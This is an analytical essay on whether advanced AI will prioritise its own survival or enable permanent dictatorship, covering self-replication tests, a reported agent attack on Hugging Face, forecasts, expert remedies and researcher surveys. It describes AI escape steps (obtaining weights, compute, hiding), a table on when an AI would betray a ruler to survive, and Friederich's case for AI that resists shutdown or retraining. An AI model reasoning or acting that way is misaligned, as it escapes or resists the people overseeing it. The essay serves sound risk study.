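The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) separately tests the steps an AI would need to copy itself: acquiring money and computing power, obtaining its own weights, installing them on another machine and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 types of task, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Models could rent cloud computers and take weights from weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves in the real world.

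Those models are now well over a year old, and the July attack showed that newer agents can get through a real company's defences, so the 2025 results probably underestimate what current models could do at the steps that involve hacking. Those results may still be a fair guide to how hard it is to open accounts and stay unnoticed, which depends more on what banks and cloud companies check.

An escaped model would also need computers to run on. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. An agent that ran only occasionally could cost much less, but many busy copies would have to earn or steal a lot of money or computing power, and larger thefts would be easier to notice.

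Stolen computers still depend on their owners for electricity and repairs, and data centres need people to fix the cooling and replace failed parts. Amodei points out that people already often work for others they have never met, so an AI without robots could hire or deceive them. The AI would then have a strong reason to keep those people alive and the economy working, at least until robots could replace them.

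### How soon more capable AI might arrive

The argument over timing became much more heated in November 2026 because of evidence from inside Anthropic, where METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but were very unsure of that figure.

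Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate comes from tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the overall improvement, but it could also be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further.

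Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predictions earlier. In 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

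The group used several methods to estimate when AI will become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date by the end of 2027, while extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. But less than three months before the group made these estimates, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group hasn't worked out what was wrong with the model, which is a good reason to distrust any particular month, but the error was in underestimating the speed of progress.

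The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had reached only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By then they had already begun to move their forecasts earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off its programmers than stop using AI to write software.

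Other people who take rapid progress seriously are less confident about 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, is more alarmed and sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and says most people in the AI safety community expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

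In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs regular surveys about AI, found that experts and superforecasters expected much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047.

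This is roughly what the AI Futures Project means by automating all white-collar work, so the two forecasts are fairly comparable. The panel's answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2050, while the AI Futures Project gives a similar chance before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, which might have changed some minds but would hardly explain a 22-year gap. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

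Much of the gap depends on how far success at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. This makes it easier to train models by rewarding success. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that this difference is growing. OpenAI's success rates support him on the size of the difference, but they also rose steeply in seven months, so they are weak evidence that progress inside the company is slow.

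The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. It distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they think people can keep control by limiting what AI systems have the power to do. Their argument could be right even if AI became a brilliant researcher in 2027, because hospitals, armies and power companies would still need years to reorganise.

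A dictator could order his officials to adopt AI faster than a democracy would. But he has good reason to be careful about using it in his own guards and army, because a mistake there could remove him from power. He might therefore adopt AI most slowly in the jobs where it would do the most to secure his rule.

### What slower progress would change

Slower progress would affect which dictatorships could benefit from AGI more than whether any could. If dictatorships keep falling at the recent rate of around 4% a year, about 92 of every 100 in power today would survive until the end of 2028, but only about 38 until the end of 2050. New ones would replace many of those that fell, so there would probably still be rulers who wanted permanent power. Forethought's argument would apply equally well in either year.

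In the meantime, rulers would keep using the weaker tools they already have. Two more decades of better censorship and surveillance might well help some regimes last longer, but they would still need soldiers and workers, who could turn against them. Slower progress would also give other countries time to catch up with whoever was ahead, making the worldwide dominance that Forethought assumes harder to reach. Very fast progress doesn't guarantee a lasting lead either. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher arrived soon, China could probably steal the method for training it and perhaps the model itself.

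The pace of progress matters to the survival prediction mostly because developers in a race have less time to get their systems' goals right, as Sutskever warned. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. An extra 20 years would allow many more experiments and incident investigations before anyone had to trust such a system. The instrumental argument would still apply to whatever developers eventually built, but they would have had more time to design systems that accept being switched off.

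Slow progress also carries a risk, because people could gradually come to depend on AI systems. If a hospital network or payment system had run on the same agents for 15 years, switching them off might be very disruptive, even if they were causing harm. The agents would not need to copy themselves or find their own electricity, because people would keep them running.

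## How experts' views of AI risk differ

### Obedience and self-preservation

The two predictions conflict because a system that puts its own survival first will obey a ruler only as long as obedience helps it survive. Evidence that AI systems put their own survival first is therefore also evidence against a dictatorship that relies on AI to stay stable. Forethought likewise expects AI to end up in charge if alignment fails.

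Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a wider version of the problem, which they call the AGI alignment dilemma. They assume an AGI powerful enough to dominate humanity. If its goals differ from the ones its designers intended, it may take control for itself. If it does what its operators want, they may use it to take control and set up a totalitarian dictatorship, which they could not do with an AGI that ignored them. The two philosophers conclude that this is a trade-off and not an inescapable dilemma, because some alignment methods might not change the risk of misuse. But they think many current methods probably raise it. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to any operator, including a secret police force.

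The two predictions conflict most if an AI puts its survival "above all else". A ruler would want his AI to protect itself against rebels, hackers and foreign spies, as long as it still let him switch it off. Self-preservation would then be an instrumental goal that serves the ruler. The hard part would be making the AI recognise whose orders take priority. Palisade's experiments suggest that current models are bad at this, because they often gave less weight to the developer's instructions than to the user's.

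### Friederich's case against obedient AI

Most work on AI safety treats alignment as the goal. Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argues that AI which reliably obeys its operators would itself create a risk of permanent tyranny. Because AGI would be far more capable than any human, a group with a monopoly on obedient AGI might have more power than nuclear weapons give anyone today. The first operators might use it well, but power could corrupt them, and others would eventually replace them. He thinks somebody would almost certainly abuse it in the end.

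He expects the risk from misaligned AGI to be highest at the start and to fall almost to zero once developers learn how to align it, but he expects the risk from obedient AGI to last as long as the technology does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first AGI has a 30% chance of being catastrophically misaligned and that, if it is obedient, there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it to set up a permanent tyranny. With an obedient AGI, the chance of tyranny would reach 30% after about 36 years and 63% after a century.

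This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If better laws and institutions reduced it quickly enough, the total risk could stay small forever. So "almost certainly" is too strong without a reason to think institutions would stop improving. Still, solving alignment would not be enough, and protections against misuse would have to last as long as the AI did.

Friederich thinks the obvious protections are weak. He doubts that a balance of power among several countries with AGI would be stable, partly because a country could use AI against another secretly and deny it, which it could not do with a nuclear strike. A democracy could allow only elected leaders to use the most powerful systems, under strict rules, but a leader who broke the rules would still have an obedient AGI. Friederich compares such an AGI to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law.

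His own proposal is AGI that serves society across generations without obeying any particular person. He compares it to a university that protects academic freedom, or to a constitutional court. Such systems would need enough independence to resist anyone who tried to take them over, and would have to make sure newer systems did the same.

This remedy for dictatorship would deliberately create some of the behaviour that people fear from an AI that puts its own survival first. An AI that resists capture has to resist some attempts to switch it off or retrain it, and it might not be able to tell a would-be dictator from an engineer correcting a dangerous mistake. Friederich admits that nobody can predict what preferences these systems would develop, and he proposes the idea "with some trepidation". He has since come to think that AGI development may have to slow down radically for things to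 go well.

### Whether both predictions could come true in one world

Both predictions could come true, one after the other. In one of Friederich's scenarios, a dictator uses obedient AGI to remove his rivals and gradually gives it more freedom to act, because it handles threats faster than he does. Eventually he can't take the power back. His subjects might see no difference, since the same drones and cameras would still control them. But the regime would no longer be a dictatorship in the sense of rule by a person or group, and the dictator's rule might have been quite short.

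Both predictions could also be true at the same time if the AI depended on the regime to survive. A democratic government would probably switch off an AI used by the secret police, so an AI that put its own survival first would have a reason to defend the dictator who protected it, even if it wasn't loyal to him.

The AI would support the ruler only until someone else offered it better terms. Suppose, using invented figures, that it estimates its chance of surviving each year at 98% under him. Plotters offer conditions that would raise this to 99%, but there is a 5% chance that their coup fails and the ruler destroys the AI.

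| How far ahead the AI looks | Chance of surviving if it stays loyal | Chance of surviving if it joins the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 94% |
| 5 years | 90% | 90% |
| 10 years | 82% | 86% |
| 20 years | 67% | 78% |

An AI would stay loyal to a ruler if it planned only a year ahead, but would betray him if it planned ten years ahead. The ruler could set up a switch to destroy the AI if he died, but the AI would then have a reason to disable the switch. Such a regime could easily outlast the ruler, because the AI's goals would not depend on who was in charge.

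### Bengio

Experts who warn about AI disagree about which of these dangers to put first. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate on instrumental convergence, puts loss of control first. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he sees autonomous agents as the central threat. He also takes tyranny seriously. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists concentration of power among strong actors as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AI.

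Bengio's premise is close to Sutskever's. In October 2025, he warned that machines much smarter than people and with "preservation goals" would be like a new competitor to humanity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). He said that in some experiments an AI forced to choose might let a person die to preserve the goals it had been given. Bostrom's argument also involves an AI protecting its goals. But Google DeepMind later found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the goal, which makes such experiments weaker evidence about ordinary use.

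Bengio says that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of the destruction of democracy, would be unacceptable, so his argument doesn't depend on the danger being likely. Someone who accepts the same evidence but tolerates more risk could reasonably reject his remedy.

That remedy is to stop building more capable systems. In the late 2026 CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says the most urgent place to act is the computing power that companies use to train their next models. He also wants to train AI differently. He compares current models to drivers who are rewarded for arriving sooner and slow down only where they know there are speed detectors. He would prefer a driver who believes that God is always watching, and so behaves well everywhere. His non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build AI of this kind, though he says it has yet to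 show that this is possible.

Bengio says that solving alignment would not be enough, because people could still use obedient superintelligent machines against one another. He thinks the temptation to abuse that power will be so great that only "incredibly strong institutions" could resist it. This answers part of Friederich's objection, but Bengio relies heavily on political reforms that he describes only in outline.

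Bengio's organization, LawZero, started with $30 million, and the governments of Canada and Germany have since given it CAN$300 million. In an open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he asks researchers at the leading companies to consider leaving and says that what LawZero and similar groups lack is time and "people like you". This advice would help him recruit, so he has an interest in giving it, although he had been warning about the risks for years before he founded LawZero.

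### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton also fears that AI will escape human control, but he worries about a wider range of harms. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the Guardian that if people manage the risks badly, they could end up with mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor and a society that has fallen apart. He compared the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and warned of an AI Chernobyl this year or next, such as a temporary failure of the financial or energy system. He rejects being called a doomsayer, however, and thinks AI could also lead to a wonderful future.

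In December 2024 Hinton estimated a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within 30 years. In November 2026 he invited Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation board member, to give a lecture series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and that even the American president could not stop them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Hinton found this terrifying and planned to pass the message on to government leaders.

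Christiano's figures depend on what he assumes. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. In Toronto he said the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if laboratories built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. Spread evenly, the 15% is about 5% a year, while Hinton's estimate is between 0.4% and 0.7% a year. But Hinton was estimating the chance of extinction, and people could lose control of AI and survive. Neither man had a record of similar events from which to derive his figure.

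Hinton's remedy is moderate compared with his fears. NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir"* (2026) reports that he wants developers to show an independent body that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must do with new medicines. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and has a less obvious commercial interest than people who run AI companies. He says that Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but prefer to make money.

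### Amodei

Amodei, who is building the technology as head of Anthropic, worries about both predictions. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that cyber risks have already arrived, that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". In a separate section on tyranny, he says that powerful AI in the wrong hands could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". He assumes that progress will continue at its present rate for another year or two and that intelligence gives enormous power to whoever controls it.

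Like Hinton, he wants independent tests, modeled on US aircraft regulation. A third party would test the largest models for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control and the ability to automate AI research. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Hinton's version puts more of the burden of proof on the developer. This could decide whether a model whose motives nobody understands is released, because its developer couldn't prove it safe and a tester might be unable to show it was dangerous.

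Testing models before release would also come too late to prevent some of the danger. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. Amodei's plan partly covers the risk from unreleased models with security standards and prompt reporting of incidents. Bengio's plan to limit training would address that risk more directly.

Amodei's measures against tyranny apply to democracies too. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic policing and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for analysis. Citizens facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as good as the government's own. He also suggests that a court or legal panel could hold the off switch for autonomous weapons, or that developers could train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority. This is a narrower version of Friederich's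 idea, since the weapons would refuse unlawful orders but still accept shutdown, and the safeguard would fail if the ruler controlled the court.

He wants democracies to share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and gradually attract other countries into their coalition. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Anthropic, which has since gone public, would gain from tighter export controls. But he also argues for rules that could block his company's products, and for checks on AI companies as well as governments.

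Bengio rejects the claim that America must build such AI before China does, arguing that neither country is ready to build it safely. Amodei could reply that a longer lead would give democracies more time to be careful. That is true only if the leading companies would use the time that way, and they are also racing one another. The two men have moved closer on the need for caution. After they and Altman addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026, Bengio wrote that Amodei's and Altman's speeches had been very similar to his own, though he thinks their companies have done too little.

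### Sutskever since 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only declared product is a safe superintelligence. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he said he would like such systems to care about sentient life. He also thought limiting the power of the strongest ones would help, though he didn't know how to do it.

An AI that cares about all sentient life would have reasons to refuse a dictator's orders, so building one would address both of Sutskever's predictions in *iHuman* better than building one that simply obeys. A cap on power would help even if developers gave the AI the wrong goals, because it would lack the enormous advantage that his highway comparison assumes. But in 2017 Sutskever told Musk that no one person should have absolute control over AGI, and he is now in a position he warned about, helping to run a private company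 that is trying to build something more powerful.

### LeCun and the critics of corporate power

LeCun thinks Sutskever and Bengio worry about the wrong machines. He has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2019 he argued that machines would not develop survival drives because people choose their objectives and would add safeguards. The events of July 2026 count against the 2019 argument, since OpenAI had disabled some safeguards and took days to notice what its agents were doing. They don't refute his claim about human-level intelligence, because agents can do a lot of damage without it.

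He worries most that a few companies will control AI. In 2023 he accused the heads of leading laboratories of stirring up fears that would bring this about, by leading to strict rules that shut out everyone else. He wants many developers to build AI and share their models openly. At the time he worked at Meta, which released its models for anyone to download and stood to lose from rules against doing so. He has since started a company to build an alternative to language models, so he would benefit if investors came to share his doubts about them.

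Some critics of AI share his fear of corporate power but not his optimism. The researcher Kate Crawford, whom Friederich quotes, wrote that existing AI systems "are designed to discriminate, to amplify hierarchies". In 2023 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors objected to a call for a pause in AI development because it focused on hypothetical future minds. They believe people and companies cause the harm by deploying automated systems, so they want transparency, legal accountability and protection for workers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, also trust ordinary institutions more than plans for superintelligence.

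Talk of an AI's desire to survive can distract attention from the company that built it and chose to run it. The July attack is a good example, because OpenAI set impossible tasks and missed the warnings. But the attack also harmed a real company, which makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical.

International officials increasingly combine the two concerns. According to Rudaw, a UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the world's most powerful AI computing capacity and China about 15%, and warned that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". In a speech covered by The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, criticised the concentration of control over AI and said the technology could threaten humanity's existence.

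### Where the remedies conflict

Measures that make it harder for AI to escape control often give somebody more control over it. The table below shows how six remedies would likely affect each danger.

| Remedy | Risk that people lose control of AI | Risk of tyranny backed by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release (Hinton, Amodei) | Lower for released models, but little changed for models still inside a company | Little changed, unless officials use approval to reward allies |
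| A halt to training more capable models (Bengio) | Lower while it lasts | Lower for future tools, but unchanged for present ones |
| Export controls to keep democracies ahead (Amodei) | Lower if they use the lead to be careful, higher if they race | Lower from foreign autocracies, but not from a democracy's own leaders |
| One international AGI project (Sutskever in *iHuman*) | Lower, because nobody has a rival to beat | Higher if a small group captures the project |
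| Open models from many developers (LeCun) | Higher, because nobody can recall a published model | Lower risk of a monopoly, but dictators get the models too |
| AGI that serves no particular person (Friederich) | Higher if its goals turn out to be wrong | Lower |

The conflict is clearest for a single international project. It would end the race that Sutskever blamed for rushed work on AI's goals. But whoever captured it would have the world's only AGI, which is very close to the dominance Forethought assumes in its argument. Caplan estimated that lasting world totalitarianism would be 250 times more likely under a world government than with as many countries as there are now. A monopoly on AGI could help to create such a government, though the project itself wouldn't be one.

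Bengio wants countries to manage advanced AI as a global public good, under treaties and with democratic safeguards. This could prevent a monopoly if several governments had to agree before anyone used the most powerful systems. As a precedent, he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

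Governments already have some central control over AI. Rudaw reports that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models three days after their release. People who fear rogue AI could be reassured that officials can make a company switch off its best systems, but those who fear tyranny could ask what would stop a president from using the same power against a company that refused to help him watch his opponents. Amodei would limit the government's power to four specified risks and add protections against political favouritism, but both would work only if the government obeyed the courts.

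Spreading AI widely avoids a single point of control, but it creates many more places where something could go wrong. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not withdraw the copies. Friederich points out that a ban on further development would need intrusive enforcement and a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, and that developers elsewhere might ignore it.

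A tyrant would gain much less from the power to stop AI than from the power to use it. An inspectorate that could shut down training runs but had no models of its own could harm companies and might favour some over others, but it could not run a drone army or read everyone's messages. Limits on training therefore create much less conflict between the remedies for the two risks than a plan to give one organisation control of the most capable AI.

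## What surveys of AI researchers show

Sutskever, Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and LeCun are far more famous than most AI researchers, and their opinions may be unusual. Several surveys have asked less prominent researchers about the dangers of AI, including its use by authoritarian rulers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 survey. They wrote to everyone they could find who had recently published at one of six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 people responded.

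The next round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses. It kept 1,580 after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake.

In both rounds, AI Impacts listed possible developments and asked respondents how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The 2023 list had eleven developments, and 1,345 people rated them. The table below shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

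| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
| Powerful AI has the wrong goals (two scenarios) | more than 30%, but no more than 71% | 46% and 43% |

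In 2024, far more researchers were seriously concerned about rulers who use AI to control people than about AI with the wrong goals. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, respondents may have rated a scenario highly because they thought it was likely, would be disastrous, or both. Some governments already use AI to control people, so a researcher could be extremely concerned about this without predicting anything new.

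The 2023 survey also included a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Sutskever's survival claim rests on a similar condition, that developers fail to set an AI's goals correctly. Of those asked, 54% called the problem Russell described very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

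### The estimates of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

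Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Number who answered | Gave at least a 10% chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

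Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. But the median answer to the second question was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers differed less than the medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few percent of them change their answers.

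The same caution applies to the main change between 2023 and 2024. Researchers became somewhat more pessimistic, but less so than one might infer from the median answer to the first question, which Portfolio reports doubled from 5% to 10%. Across all three questions, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance rose only from about 47% to 51%. Researchers also gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, instead of 2047.

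When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

These answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the attack on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a newer, much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Almost two thirds found it very or somewhat plausible that AI that can improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Most still thought the main risks came from how people use AI and how it affects society. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage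 points, so the poll can't show whether the events of July changed many researchers' views.

### A survey with an open question

A team at University College London got very different results by letting researchers describe their worries in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. The team surveyed them in June and July 2024, about halfway between the two AI Impacts rounds. Respondents worked in 92 countries, and only 11% of those who named a country worked in the UK.

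One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The table below shows the four largest categories and some smaller ones relevant to Sutskever's predictions.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
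| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Manipulation of people | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers put existential risk first. They see this as a corrective to AI safety research that focuses on long-term, speculative risks, and conclude that most researchers view AI as the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

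The figure depends partly on how the answers were sorted. Someone who feared losing control of AI might appear under existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent AI or disempowerment. These four categories add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use, though the true total is lower if some answers were counted more than once. Even at 10.4%, about nine researchers in ten named something else.

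There is no category for authoritarian rule. An answer about dictators could have gone under malicious use, manipulation, privacy or concentration of power, so the number of researchers who mentioned dictators is unknown. The team's example of concentration of power is about "a few corporate actors", which is closer to LeCun's worry than to Sutskever's.

### Why a list and an open question give different results

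A researcher can be seriously concerned about many things but most worried about only one. Suppose she is extremely concerned about false information, and substantially concerned about both authoritarian control and AI with the wrong goals. AI Impacts would count her as seriously concerned about all three, but she would probably name only false information in answer to the London team's open question. If every researcher answered this way, AI Impacts would report that 100% were seriously concerned about authoritarian control, while the London team would report that 0% named it.

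The real answers are similar. The top five percentages in the 2023 list add up to 382%, so respondents gave high ratings to nearly four of those five scenarios on average.

A list also reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of, which tends to raise the number who say they are worried. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, often something they have recently read about or met at work. A small chance of a terrible event may not come to mind first, even for someone who takes it seriously. Both surveys can therefore be right, since the list is better evidence that a worry is common and the open question is better evidence of what researchers would put first.

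Some of the disagreement among researchers is about how capable AI will become. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because someone who doubts AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear what it would do to survive.

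### Power as seen by a wider group of experts

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed a wider group than AI researchers alone. Its 272 participants included professors, government policymakers and specialists in corporate risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and can revise them after seeing the others' answers.

The experts placed the centralisation of power among the five most severe of 24 risks. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger. MIT's broad definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. Its definition of centralised power is mostly about the owners of powerful AI and the inequality they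 could create. A dictatorship could be one of the outcomes the experts had in mind, but their estimate is not a forecast of one.

One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the ones best placed to benefit from it. This comes closer to the idea of lock-in than any other answer in these surveys, but it is one person's comment. A five-year estimate can't show whether the experts as a group expected concentrated power to last.

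### How the public compares

The public seems more pessimistic than researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults. Of those surveyed, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought people were somewhat or very likely to lose control of it.

These figures are not directly comparable with the researchers' estimates, because people may mean different probabilities by "somewhat likely". But few people would use the phrase for a 5% or 10% chance, and AI Impacts' question also covered outcomes short of extinction, which should have raised its numbers. Of the Americans who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, so the respondents were not simply hostile to AI.

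O'Donovan and colleagues compared the AI researchers they surveyed with the British public and found a similar gap in overall attitude. Among the public, 28% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. But both groups chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent, or almost entirely, from misunderstandings of AI research. But the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was at least 5%, so researchers who dismiss popular fears do not necessarily think the danger is negligible.

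### Who answers the surveys

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 responded. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many people with no worries about AI had never opened the survey. In the most extreme case, if none of the nonrespondents were seriously concerned about authoritarian control, the share of all contacted researchers with that concern would be about 11%, compared with 73% of respondents.

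Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a large bias is very unlikely. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid, so people had a reason to take part whatever their views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, which suggests that the questions about extinction did not drive sceptics away. She also found that people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else.

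That last check is a good answer to the claim that activists inflated the median, but it doesn't rule out smaller biases, and Grace found some. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they thought extinction or disempowerment was more likely, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall estimate slightly.

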